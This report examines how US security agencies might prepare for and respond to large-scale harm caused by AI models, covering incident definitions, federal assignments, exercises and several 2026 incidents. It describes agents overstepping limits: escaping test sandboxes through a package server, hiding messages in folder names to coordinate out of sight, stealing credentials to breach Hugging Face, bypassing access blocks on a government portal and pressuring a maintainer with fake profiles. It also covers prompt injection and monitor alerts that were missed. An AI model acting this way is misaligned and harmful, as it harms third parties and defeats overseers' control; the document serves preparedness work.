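# How national security institutions might respond to large-scale harm caused by an AI model

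## What large-scale harm from an AI model means and who would respond

Governments have plans for cyberattacks, epidemics and failures of critical infrastructure. An artificial intelligence (AI) model could cause or enable any of these, and the response would have to address the model, the company that trained it and every other running copy, as well as the damage. Most of that work would fall to security, intelligence and emergency agencies. They would have to learn of the incident, establish who or what caused it (attribution), stop it from spreading (containment), decide what to do about the developer and its further training of models, and deal with other governments, often before the facts were clear.

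No catastrophe of this kind has been confirmed, though smaller incidents occurred in 2026. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga said that between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta together gave roughly 30 accounts of AI systems taking unauthorised actions during training or testing. Most companies that train the most capable models are American, so the US government would probably have to act early wherever the damage occurred.

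### Models, weights, training runs and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can repair software, find flaws in it and answer questions about virology, so its developer (the company that trains it) cannot remove the dangerous uses by building it for one job. Because other companies often deploy the model in their own products, the developer may not know who is using it or for what.

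Developers produce or improve a model in a training run, a computing process that lasts weeks or months and adjusts an enormous set of numbers to make the model's output better. Anyone with these numbers, called the model weights, and enough hardware can run the model. A government can ask a developer to switch off a model that stays on the developer's servers, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published.

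An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account, so it can carry out many steps with little human supervision. It can send a message, run a program or move money itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person follows it.

US documents from late 2026 use "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", a change that Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to make. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, citing Marine Corps guidance, reports that the new term covers the same technologies as the statutory definition of AI and leaves the rules on security, privacy and procurement unchanged. The term therefore implies no technical threshold, although in older writing "superintelligence" usually meant a system far beyond human ability.

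### Three routes to harm

Misuse is harm that a person causes with a model's help. In a hypothetical case, someone with a little laboratory training asks a model why his cultures keep failing, corrects the fault and releases a pathogen. Investigators would focus on the model's uplift, meaning how much it added to what he could have done without it.

In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks the limits its operator set. For example, an agent told to attack a practice network might find a way onto the internet and disable a hospital group's servers.

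Indirect harm comes from reactions to AI. For example, a false report that a model has broken into a large bank could set off withdrawals that cause the bank to fail. Authorities could also shut down a data centre to stop a suspected AI agent, and in doing so cut off an emergency telephone service that runs there.

Federal guidance is starting to separate some of these cases. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, may split its core incident-response guide in two. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and the other would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that cause harm. The two are separated because a system can be technically secure and still do damage. Indirect harm fits neither part well, since the model may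 have worked properly or played no role in the event.

### When an action counts as uninstructed

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, published a joint definition of a "control incident" as part of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate agents. According to a summary in the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant actions without being instructed to, and those actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to define the task or maintain human oversight. These limits can be implicit, so an agent may cause a control incident without breaking a written rule. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent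 risk of one, such as when an agent finds an open route out of its test environment and a monitor stops it in time.

The agencies compare a control incident, where the AI system is the source, with the statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both if an AI agent breaks into someone else's network, but a control incident need not involve hacking. The National Law Review lists unauthorised financial transactions, messages to outside parties and the manipulation of physical machinery among the agencies' examples.

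The agencies class an agent's action as "uninstructed" only if it departs from the agent's mandate and neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides text in a web page or e-mail that an agent will read, and the model follows the text as though it were a command. The agencies class the resulting action as instructed because the attacker directed it, even though the operator never wanted it. They treat a backdoored model, one that somebody has deliberately altered to misbehave, the same way.

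This distinction is useful in practice because it affects what responders look for. After a prompt injection, investigators look for a human attacker and engineers look for the channel through which the text came in. If there was no attacker, the fault may lie in the model or its training, so responders also have to suspect every other agent running on the same weights.

The Mitiga executive in TechRadar objects that the definition leaves out a large class of harmful agent behaviour, and that the document addresses those who train and evaluate agents, though the organisations whose systems were hit were doing neither. As a security vendor, Mitiga has an interest in a wider definition, but the second objection is hard to dismiss. A hospital that loses its records suffers the same loss whether the cause was a control incident or an attack, and it cannot read the agent's logs to find out which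 it was. In the first hours, responders would have to treat both as possible.

### What "at scale" can mean

Two state laws set numerical thresholds for large-scale harm from AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, treats a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments rewrote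 much of the act to follow California's law, so the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 may not keep the threshold of 100 people.

Developers can use these thresholds to decide which risks to plan for, but the thresholds are poorly suited to detecting an emergency as it begins. In the first week of an outbreak, only a dozen people might be seriously ill, even if the eventual toll will be in the thousands. The thresholds also exclude much indirect harm. California's law does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage, so a market panic over a model could destroy many billions of dollars without reaching the threshold.

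### What the June 2026 order and NSPM-11 assigned

In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security, and a National Security Presidential Memorandum (NSPM-11) on AI in the national security agencies. The division of labour below follows *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices.

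Most of the order concerns cyber risk before a model's release. The Treasury, NSA and CISA lead work on a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of NSA uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury co-leads a voluntary framework that lets developers share models with the government before release. It also runs a new clearinghouse that works with AI companies and infrastructure operators to scan software for vulnerabilities, validate the findings and decide how to distribute patches. CISA issues binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems and helps states and infrastructure operators obtain defensive tools.

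Under NSPM-11, NSA's AI Security Center, since renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center, is to build partnerships with willing companies. These could include joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff and stronger security at data centres. The Director of National Intelligence leads on collecting and analysing intelligence about foreign AI. The Energy Department is to commission high-security computing facilities and a test range. The State Department helps write a strategy for working with allies, and the Office of Personnel Management creates a reserve of vetted outside experts.

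Little of this settles who would take charge after harm has occurred. Horizon's account lists no agency assigned to lead the response to damage caused by an American model, and neither document singles out the FBI, which investigates computer intrusions. The assignments also reflect what alarmed officials at the time. The Treasury had almost no role in AI policy until Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability led Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to call in the heads of the largest banks. If a comparable shock involved biology, Horizon expects that offices with experience of biological incidents would take a larger role.

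The role of the Commerce Department's AI centre is also disputed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The order gave NIST, its parent agency, only a consulting role, and NSPM-11 did not mention Commerce. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should evaluate models, rather than an intelligence agency. Yet according to *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST slides (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan had already put NIST and CAISI in charge of bringing AI into response standards.

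Congress and the research institutes have no operational command. In an emergency, congressional committees could summon officials and executives, provide money and write new law. A Senate subcommittee examined the Action Plan at a hearing in September 2025, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2025). Among the institutes, RAND does research for defence and other agencies. A report on AI preparedness from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) names incident response as one of three capacities that government needs, along with situational awareness and policy agility.

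The tasks in the table are inferences from these assignments and from each body's ordinary duties.

| Body | Probable task in an incident | Basis or limit |
|---|---|---|
| White House offices | Coordinate agencies; bring the hardest decisions to the President | The Chief of Staff has a part in both June documents; the National Cyber Director's office has a few dozen staff |
| Director of National Intelligence, CIA | Judge whether a foreign state is involved | The Director leads on foreign AI under NSPM-11 |
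| NSA | Analyse the attack and the model's cyber capability | Designates covered frontier models |
| CISA | Help victims and infrastructure operators contain the damage; direct civilian agencies to act | Lost about a third of its staff in the year to June 2026 |
| FBI | Investigate, secure evidence, identify people responsible | Leads federal investigations of cyber intrusions |
| Treasury | Protect banks and payments; help set priorities for patches | Runs the vulnerability clearinghouse |
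| Commerce, including CAISSI | Test the model; apply export controls | Access to models rests on voluntary agreements |
| Energy and the national laboratories | Run classified tests; supply nuclear, chemical and biological expertise | The order gives Energy no task; NSPM-11 gives it several |
| Health and Human Services | Lead the medical and public health response to a biological agent | Ordinary duty; absent from Horizon's list |
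| State | Inform and consult allies | One assignment in NSPM-11 |
| Congressional committees | Oversight, funding, legislation | No operational role |
| RAND, CNAS and similar institutes | Analysis, exercises, outside advice | No legal authority |

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the group, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press story *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), published in Fortune. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary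 Pete Hegseth are members, the Hindustan Times reports, and Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks are outside advisers.

The Force's charter comes closer to incident response than the June documents do. It directs the group to identify measures that would help government and industry prepare for and respond to threats to the homeland, according to the Croatian broadcaster N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, which relays the copy POLITICO obtained. The NSA and the Department of Health and Human Services have seats in the group. The subjects include finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, with biosecurity and the water supply singled out. The Hindustan Times adds that the charter proposes to examine whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

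The Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to send Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of too much regulation. The members also agreed to commission a separate risk study from the President's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September, and Michael will build a system for developers to report problems. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

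On this evidence, it is doubtful that the Force could manage an emergency. It is a temporary body with a mandate to recommend, though Wiles may extend its term or hand its functions to another agency. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authority. Kupor suggested firmer methods in an interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He said independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement, and he pointed to existing product-liability law.

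The Justice Department has since added its own body, the Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November. Its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's note, the task force organises civil and criminal enforcement involving AI, keeps investigations by different offices from conflicting, and serves as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. This gives prosecutors and the FBI a defined channel to the White House effort. The founding memorandum refers to misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and individuals or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. An AI agent that does serious damage without anyone's instructions fits that description poorly, unless prosecutors can show that the company running it broke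 the law.

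## Preparing plans, exercises and staff before an incident

By November 2026 several federal bodies had AI in their remit, but duty officers also need to know whom to call when an incident happens outside working hours. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) divides an emergency plan into three steps. Officials have to receive information about a threat (detection), recognise it as a threat and pass it to people senior enough to act (escalation), and then intervene in time (response). Any step can fail even if the other two work.

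### What a plan has to settle in advance

In one hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI developer sees at nine on a Friday evening that an agent has copied its own model weights to a rented server abroad and started a second copy of itself there. No one is hurt, and the copy has so far done nothing.

Officials need an agreed trigger for an emergency response. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response, and no common approach to escalation in developers' safety frameworks. Without a trigger, an official would have to argue that a copied file justifies waking a cabinet secretary, and might well delay. The casualty thresholds in state law would be met too late. A usable trigger is an early sign, such as weights leaving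 the developer's control. But a low trigger produces false alarms that wear staff out, and a developer that expects every call to end in an order to stop training will make fewer calls. Stages would ease this problem. The first trigger might only open a conference call, and orders would have to wait for a later one.

After an alert, several agencies would have a reason to act. The FBI might ask the developer to keep the affected servers running as evidence while CISA asks it to disconnect them. The NSA might suspect a foreign theft, and the Commerce Department's AI centre would want the model for testing. If no agency leads, the developer has to choose between their requests, and the June 2026 documents name no lead for this case. For serious cyberattacks, the government has the Cyber Response Group, a committee of senior officials created by a presidential memorandum in 2016. It also meets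 between incidents, and in a large incident it can set up a smaller group to run operations, as it did after the SolarWinds breach of 2020. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommends a similar standing group for AI.

The lead agency also has to know which measures it can order and which it can only request. CISA can issue emergency directives that civilian agencies must obey within hours or days, and in 2024 it used one to make them disconnect a remote-access product within two days. Egan and colleagues point out that these directives do not bind military and intelligence systems, independent agencies or private companies, apart from companies that run systems for the government. CISA therefore could not use one to compel the developer or the owner of the rented server to act. If officials discover this during an incident, they lose hours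 to legal argument. A plan can list which official may order each measure and mark the measures that need a company's consent.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that the plan include contact details for AI companies, national security staff and compute providers (companies that rent out processors). In the example, the provider is the most important contact because its staff can switch off the second copy, which the developer's staff may be unable to do. People outside government also need a way to reach it. In one of the paper's scenarios, worried employees of a developer could warn the government, but they do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

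An agent that has copied its own weights may also be able to read the developer's e-mail, so responders who use that e-mail to plan could reveal their plans to the agent. If intelligence agencies know who rents the foreign server, they can tell only people with a security clearance, and few of the engineers involved are likely to have one. Separate telephones and a few cleared employees at each developer would address both problems, but officials cannot arrange either quickly during an incident. If the damage reaches the mobile network or a large cloud provider, responders will also need paper copies of the plan, another way to communicate and an agreed meeting place.

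Plans also go out of date. The government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and then did not substantially revise it for eight years.

### Where the main proposals disagree

Wasil and colleagues base their advice on three hypothetical scenarios. In the first, a company uses a model for AI research, and progress speeds up about tenfold. Tests suggest that the model will soon be able to deceive the people who check it. The safety team asks to slow down, but the leadership refuses for fear of a less careful competitor, and the company eventually loses control. Wasil and colleagues want the government to respond to the warning signs within 48 hours by halting development of the system, securing the weights and convening AI and national security experts. In the second scenario, a foreign state steals the weights of a similar model, probably with an insider's help, while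 the developer is preparing better safeguards. In the third, a company publishes the weights of a model with safeguards against questions about biological weapons, and within a few months somebody finds a cheap way to bypass them.

The paper describes an emergency response only for the first scenario. For the other two it recommends prevention, because nobody can recall model weights once they have spread. That reasoning holds for containing the model, but a government in the third scenario could still look for outbreaks and prepare treatments, which the paper does not cover.

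Under their proposals, government officials would regularly interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps every month, and inspectors would work on site, as they do at nuclear plants. A new preparedness office, modelled on the White House's pandemic office, would write the plans, and regular drills would test whether the arrangements work.

Somani and colleagues deal only with loss of control, and they are less confident that anyone could stop it. They conclude that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Under their plan, developers would do much of the work, including writing escalation protocols, training staff in them and preparing fast, flexible containment measures. Governments would agree on a definition of loss of control, track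 computing resources and consider making incident reports mandatory.

Egan and colleagues wrote for an administration that distrusts regulation, and they present preparedness as a protection for the industry. They argue that a bad accident could set AI back as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. They want incident playbooks that tell responders how to contain damage, and policy playbooks that list the powers officials could use to change the rules quickly. An ordinary regulation can take two to three years, and the length of the software tasks that models could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days between President Trump's January 2025 order on AI and the Action Plan.

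The main disagreement is over when the government should step in. Wasil and colleagues would halt a system if tests showed it had dangerous capabilities, even if it had not yet harmed anyone, and they think the United States would then probably nationalise the most dangerous AI development. Egan and colleagues warn against "policies built solely on speculative fears" and would keep information-sharing voluntary, with a compulsory scheme ready in case that proves inadequate. The better approach depends on whether smaller failures will come before a serious one. If they do, the government will have time to see that the voluntary system is inadequate and replace it. If a dangerous model behaves well until it escapes, as in Wasil's first scenario, the government will act too late. The incidents of 2026 were small and several developers disclosed their own, which so far fits the approach Egan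 and colleagues prefer, but those incidents are weak evidence of how a much more capable model would fail.

Proposals also differ on who should be in charge. Wasil and colleagues favour a new office. Egan and colleagues would make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and add a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council. A new office would have clear responsibility but no experience. CAISI had some technical expertise but could not give orders to other agencies. The later Super Intelligence Force has the rank to coordinate departments, but its mandate is temporary.

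### Finding experts within days

All of these proposals depend on specialists whom the government mostly does not employ. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* describes seven crises that could plausibly occur within two to five years. They include AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, the use of a model to design biological agents, and a failure in a deployed defence system that sets off an unintended military escalation. These crises require different specialists, since someone who can trace an AI agent through a network may know nothing about virology. The institute found that the capable federal teams are often small, overextended and short of the mix of expertise needed for a crisis that spans several fields.

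Agencies already have legal authority to appoint experts and consultants, hire under a set of exceptions known as Schedule A, and borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. These routes can be too slow, because hiring typically takes months and clearances add delay. Conflict-of-interest rules also exclude some candidates. The institute therefore proposes a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of technical experts from several sectors who would already hold clearances when agencies called them up in a crisis. It also recommends new authority to hire from private companies, and contracts that agencies sign in advance and activate only when needed.

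NSPM-11 takes up part of this idea by having the Office of Personnel Management create a reserve of vetted outside experts. Early vetting should remove one of the longest delays, but it will not make the experts independent. The people who best understand a failing model usually work for the company that trained it, and that company has an interest in what an investigation finds. In a serious incident, the company will also need them at the same time as the government. A reserve would have to include people from rival developers, universities and the national laboratories, with rules set beforehand on which of them may see the affected company's secrets.

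Egan and colleagues put more weight on permanent staff. They estimated that a CAISI of 100 people, including ten cyber experts and ten biology experts, would cost $59.2 million a year. Congress had set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. They argue that outside experts should complement internal staff but cannot replace them, partly because much of the relevant information is classified. The two approaches are compatible, but permanent staff have to come first, because someone inside the government must know which expert to call and be able to judge the answer.

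### CISA's exercises and the 2025 playbook

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a simulated emergency without touching any real system. CISA held the federal government's first such exercise on AI with the private sector on 13 June 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's note *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024). More than 50 AI experts attended the four-hour exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Participants included the FBI, the NSA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir. Observers came from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

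In the first exercise, participants worked through a cybersecurity incident in a system that uses AI and practised sharing information about it across their organisations. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that some of them said such an attack calls for a different playbook from a typical hack. CISA drafted one and tested it in a second exercise in September 2024, this time with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems (CISA, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*). The agency published the finished *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025.

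The playbook usefully explains how companies can voluntarily share information with CISA, but it covers a narrow kind of incident. Its working definition, which Raunak and Cihon quote in their NIST slides, covers events that unlawfully endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that it enables or creates, or of the information on them. This treats the AI system as the target of harm. The definition excludes cases where a model that is working correctly helps someone grow a pathogen, and probably also cases where an agent breaks into a third party's network. Egan and colleagues asked for a wider definition that would include attacks carried out with AI, and failures or misuse that endanger infrastructure or national security.

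### RAND's "day after" games

RAND's exercises treat AI as the possible cause of the harm. In each of its "day after" games, 10 to 16 people spend two hours on an invented crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. In many runs they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. Governments elsewhere have tried similar exercises, including a full-day one that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted in spring 2025.

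*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the "robot insurgency" scenario, which began that same spring. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through systems worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

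The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had acted alone, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess would have serious consequences. The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

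The players also found that they could not carry out some of their decisions. All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and cut infrastructure off from attack, but they did not know which systems were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. To decide what to protect, they used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. Many of the robots might be imports, so officials would have to work with foreign manufacturers. Some players thought that an off switch would have to be physical, in case the attacker controlled the software. The players wanted secure communications, backup systems and a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar model. Many noted that the people suited to such a team work mostly in the private sector.

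*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second RAND game, the "viral uplift" scenario, which was run ten times with 119 participants. In it, a virus made with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. The players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only added to it, and about whether to restrict models or pursue the people who might misuse them.

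### What an exercise can show

Tabletop exercises are good at exposing what people do not know. If several groups of experienced officials ask for the same list and nobody has it, the government probably needs that list. Exercises also show where departments' goals conflict, and they let people who would have to cooperate in an incident meet beforehand.

An exercise cannot show how likely its crisis is, or whether the measures players choose would work. In the robot insurgency game, the designers decided that the agents would spread worldwide, and they say they deliberately leaned towards loss of control. They also withheld the culprit's identity in the first turn, so it is unsurprising that players called attribution a central need. The game then skipped a week and revealed the culprit, which left out the period when real analysts would be struggling to identify it. The divergence in players'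 preferred responses is a more informative finding than their call for attribution.

The results also depend on who plays. Of the 50 participants across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials, and one run had a single official among 12 people. RAND chose many of the others for their knowledge of AI. Officials who had never thought about the subject might take longer to accept that an agent was responsible, or might refuse to believe it. Smith and colleagues plan to compare more runs before judging which policies are best, and they present the current results as a list of questions and needs.

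The scenario now seems less strange. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet without permission and carried out a hack. CNAS describes this as the first publicly known incident of its kind. It was far smaller than the attack in the game, but planners now have a real sequence of events to rehearse.

Officials can learn things from a drill that they cannot learn from a discussion. They could call every number on the contact list at two in the morning, ask a developer to revoke an agent's access in a test system and time how long it takes, or try to reach one another with the usual network switched off. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills for this reason. Egan and colleagues suggest that the government could also stress-test AI companies' readiness, much as regulators stress-test banks.

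### What the Action Plan promised and what followed

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledged that AI systems might fail in ways that affect critical services. It assigned incident response work to several agencies, which have made slow progress.

| Commitment | Responsible | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI into response standards and frameworks | NIST, including CAISI | Two workstreams proposed in May 2026; ten voluntary practices on control incidents published in October 2026 |
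| Build AI into the technical capabilities of response teams, for example their "fly-away kits" | NIST, with industry | The two workstreams cover guidance only |
| Add AI to CISA's incident and vulnerability playbooks | Homeland Security, CAISI, National Cyber Director | Unfinished in November 2025 |
| Create a centre where infrastructure operators share information on AI threats | Homeland Security | Not yet operating in November 2025 |

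Ten months after the plan, NIST was still defining the problem. At a workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon asked the audience whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents were really different from others. They proposed two pieces of guidance, one of which, on misuse and malfunction, would fill the gap left by CISA's 2025 playbook. Their list of existing resources included a Japanese government guide and a guidebook from IQT but no updated CISA playbook, which suggests that the update had not appeared by then.

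The October practices are written for companies and give federal officials no guidance on who leads, what triggers a response or what to do about a fly-away kit, the portable equipment a response team carries to a victim's site. Consulting industry before writing a standard is still reasonable, and poor guidance could be worse than none.

CISA would have to do much of the remaining work, but it lost about a third of its staff in the year to June 2026. It ran both AI exercises, wrote the playbook and issues emergency directives, and the June order gave it more to do. Headcount figures do not show whether the people who organised the exercises left. If they did, CISA may have lost many of the personal contacts at AI companies that the exercises were meant to build.

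## Learning of an incident in time

A government can't act on an emergency plan until someone tells it that there is an emergency. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of that year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI developers and the companies that rogue agents had broken into. Officials depend on much the same groups, each of which sees only part of what happens.

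### Who would notice first

The developer usually sees the most. Its logs can record the commands an agent runs and the reasoning the model writes down, so the developer can catch a control incident before anyone is hurt. It may also spot a customer who spends weeks asking for help with malware. But it can't see what happens when someone else runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, as a criminal might do to power a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next). *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration from June 2026 in which publicly available models, running locally, powered a worm that changed its strategy as it spread.

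Victims who notice damage often cannot tell what caused it, and they may miss an incident that looks like ordinary use. In May and August 2026, an Anthropic model being tested could not load a practice copy of a government form, so it found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Hoefer writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) that Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

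Intelligence agencies are best placed to learn that a foreign state has stolen model weights or used a model in an attack. They would probably miss an accident inside an American company, because US law restricts their surveillance of Americans.

Outside researchers can find what a developer has overlooked. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, one agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. But outside researchers cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access, and they do not see customers' private conversations.

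A whistleblower can expose an incident that managers are hiding. California's frontier AI law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. But employees cannot report an incident that nobody at the company has noticed, and unnoticed incidents were common in 2026.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

On 13 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shut out a group of OpenAI's agents that had broken into its servers. Signs of trouble had appeared on OpenAI's own network two months earlier. OpenAI reconstructed the sequence of events in a technical report published in August.

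OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, computing environments with little or no internet access. Agents could still fetch software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran on its own network. On 8 May an agent that needed online files it couldn't reach for its task tried to break out of its sandbox through Artifactory. It failed, but left a file behind. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and other agents began to trade requests and information in the same way. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time an OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages and some forbidden internet access.

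On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws, gained administrator rights over Artifactory. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage, and a second alert led responders to discover the takeover. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. Incident response leaders did not yet understand that the agents were passing messages to each other, or why it mattered. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

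The next day agents set up a new message board by hiding text in folder names. On 9 July one of them got out through another unknown flaw in Artifactory. Agents then searched Hugging Face for material that would help them pass the test. They found users' credentials exposed online, and on 11 July one agent published a rigged dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal its credentials. By the end, agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. The daily totals in Hugging Face's records add up to 17,613 actions, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

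Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch that day to ask about the attack, apparently unaware of its part in it. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI identified the attack on Artifactory on 19 July, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

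OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. A week later, it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it was still notifying the owners of affected services (OpenAI, 2026). Even a prompt first report may therefore leave out some victims.

OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour. Their remit covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The evidence about the warnings missed in May and June, which matter most for early detection, therefore comes largely from OpenAI.

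### The Medicare portal and the other disclosures

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines encountered access blocks at Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It bypassed them, opened nonpublic files and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page. No personal Medicare information is known to have been exposed. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian, reports that the agent also reached three other systems and that OpenAI learned of the incident in August. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident, though UA.News gives the date only as mid-September.

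Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* explains that a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic had told the models they were in a closed simulation, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) traces the breaches back to April.

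Anthropic probably found the incidents around 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner Irregular had seen unexpected outbound traffic before that date. They also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. If the logs existed and nobody read them, Anthropic could have learned of the incidents months sooner.

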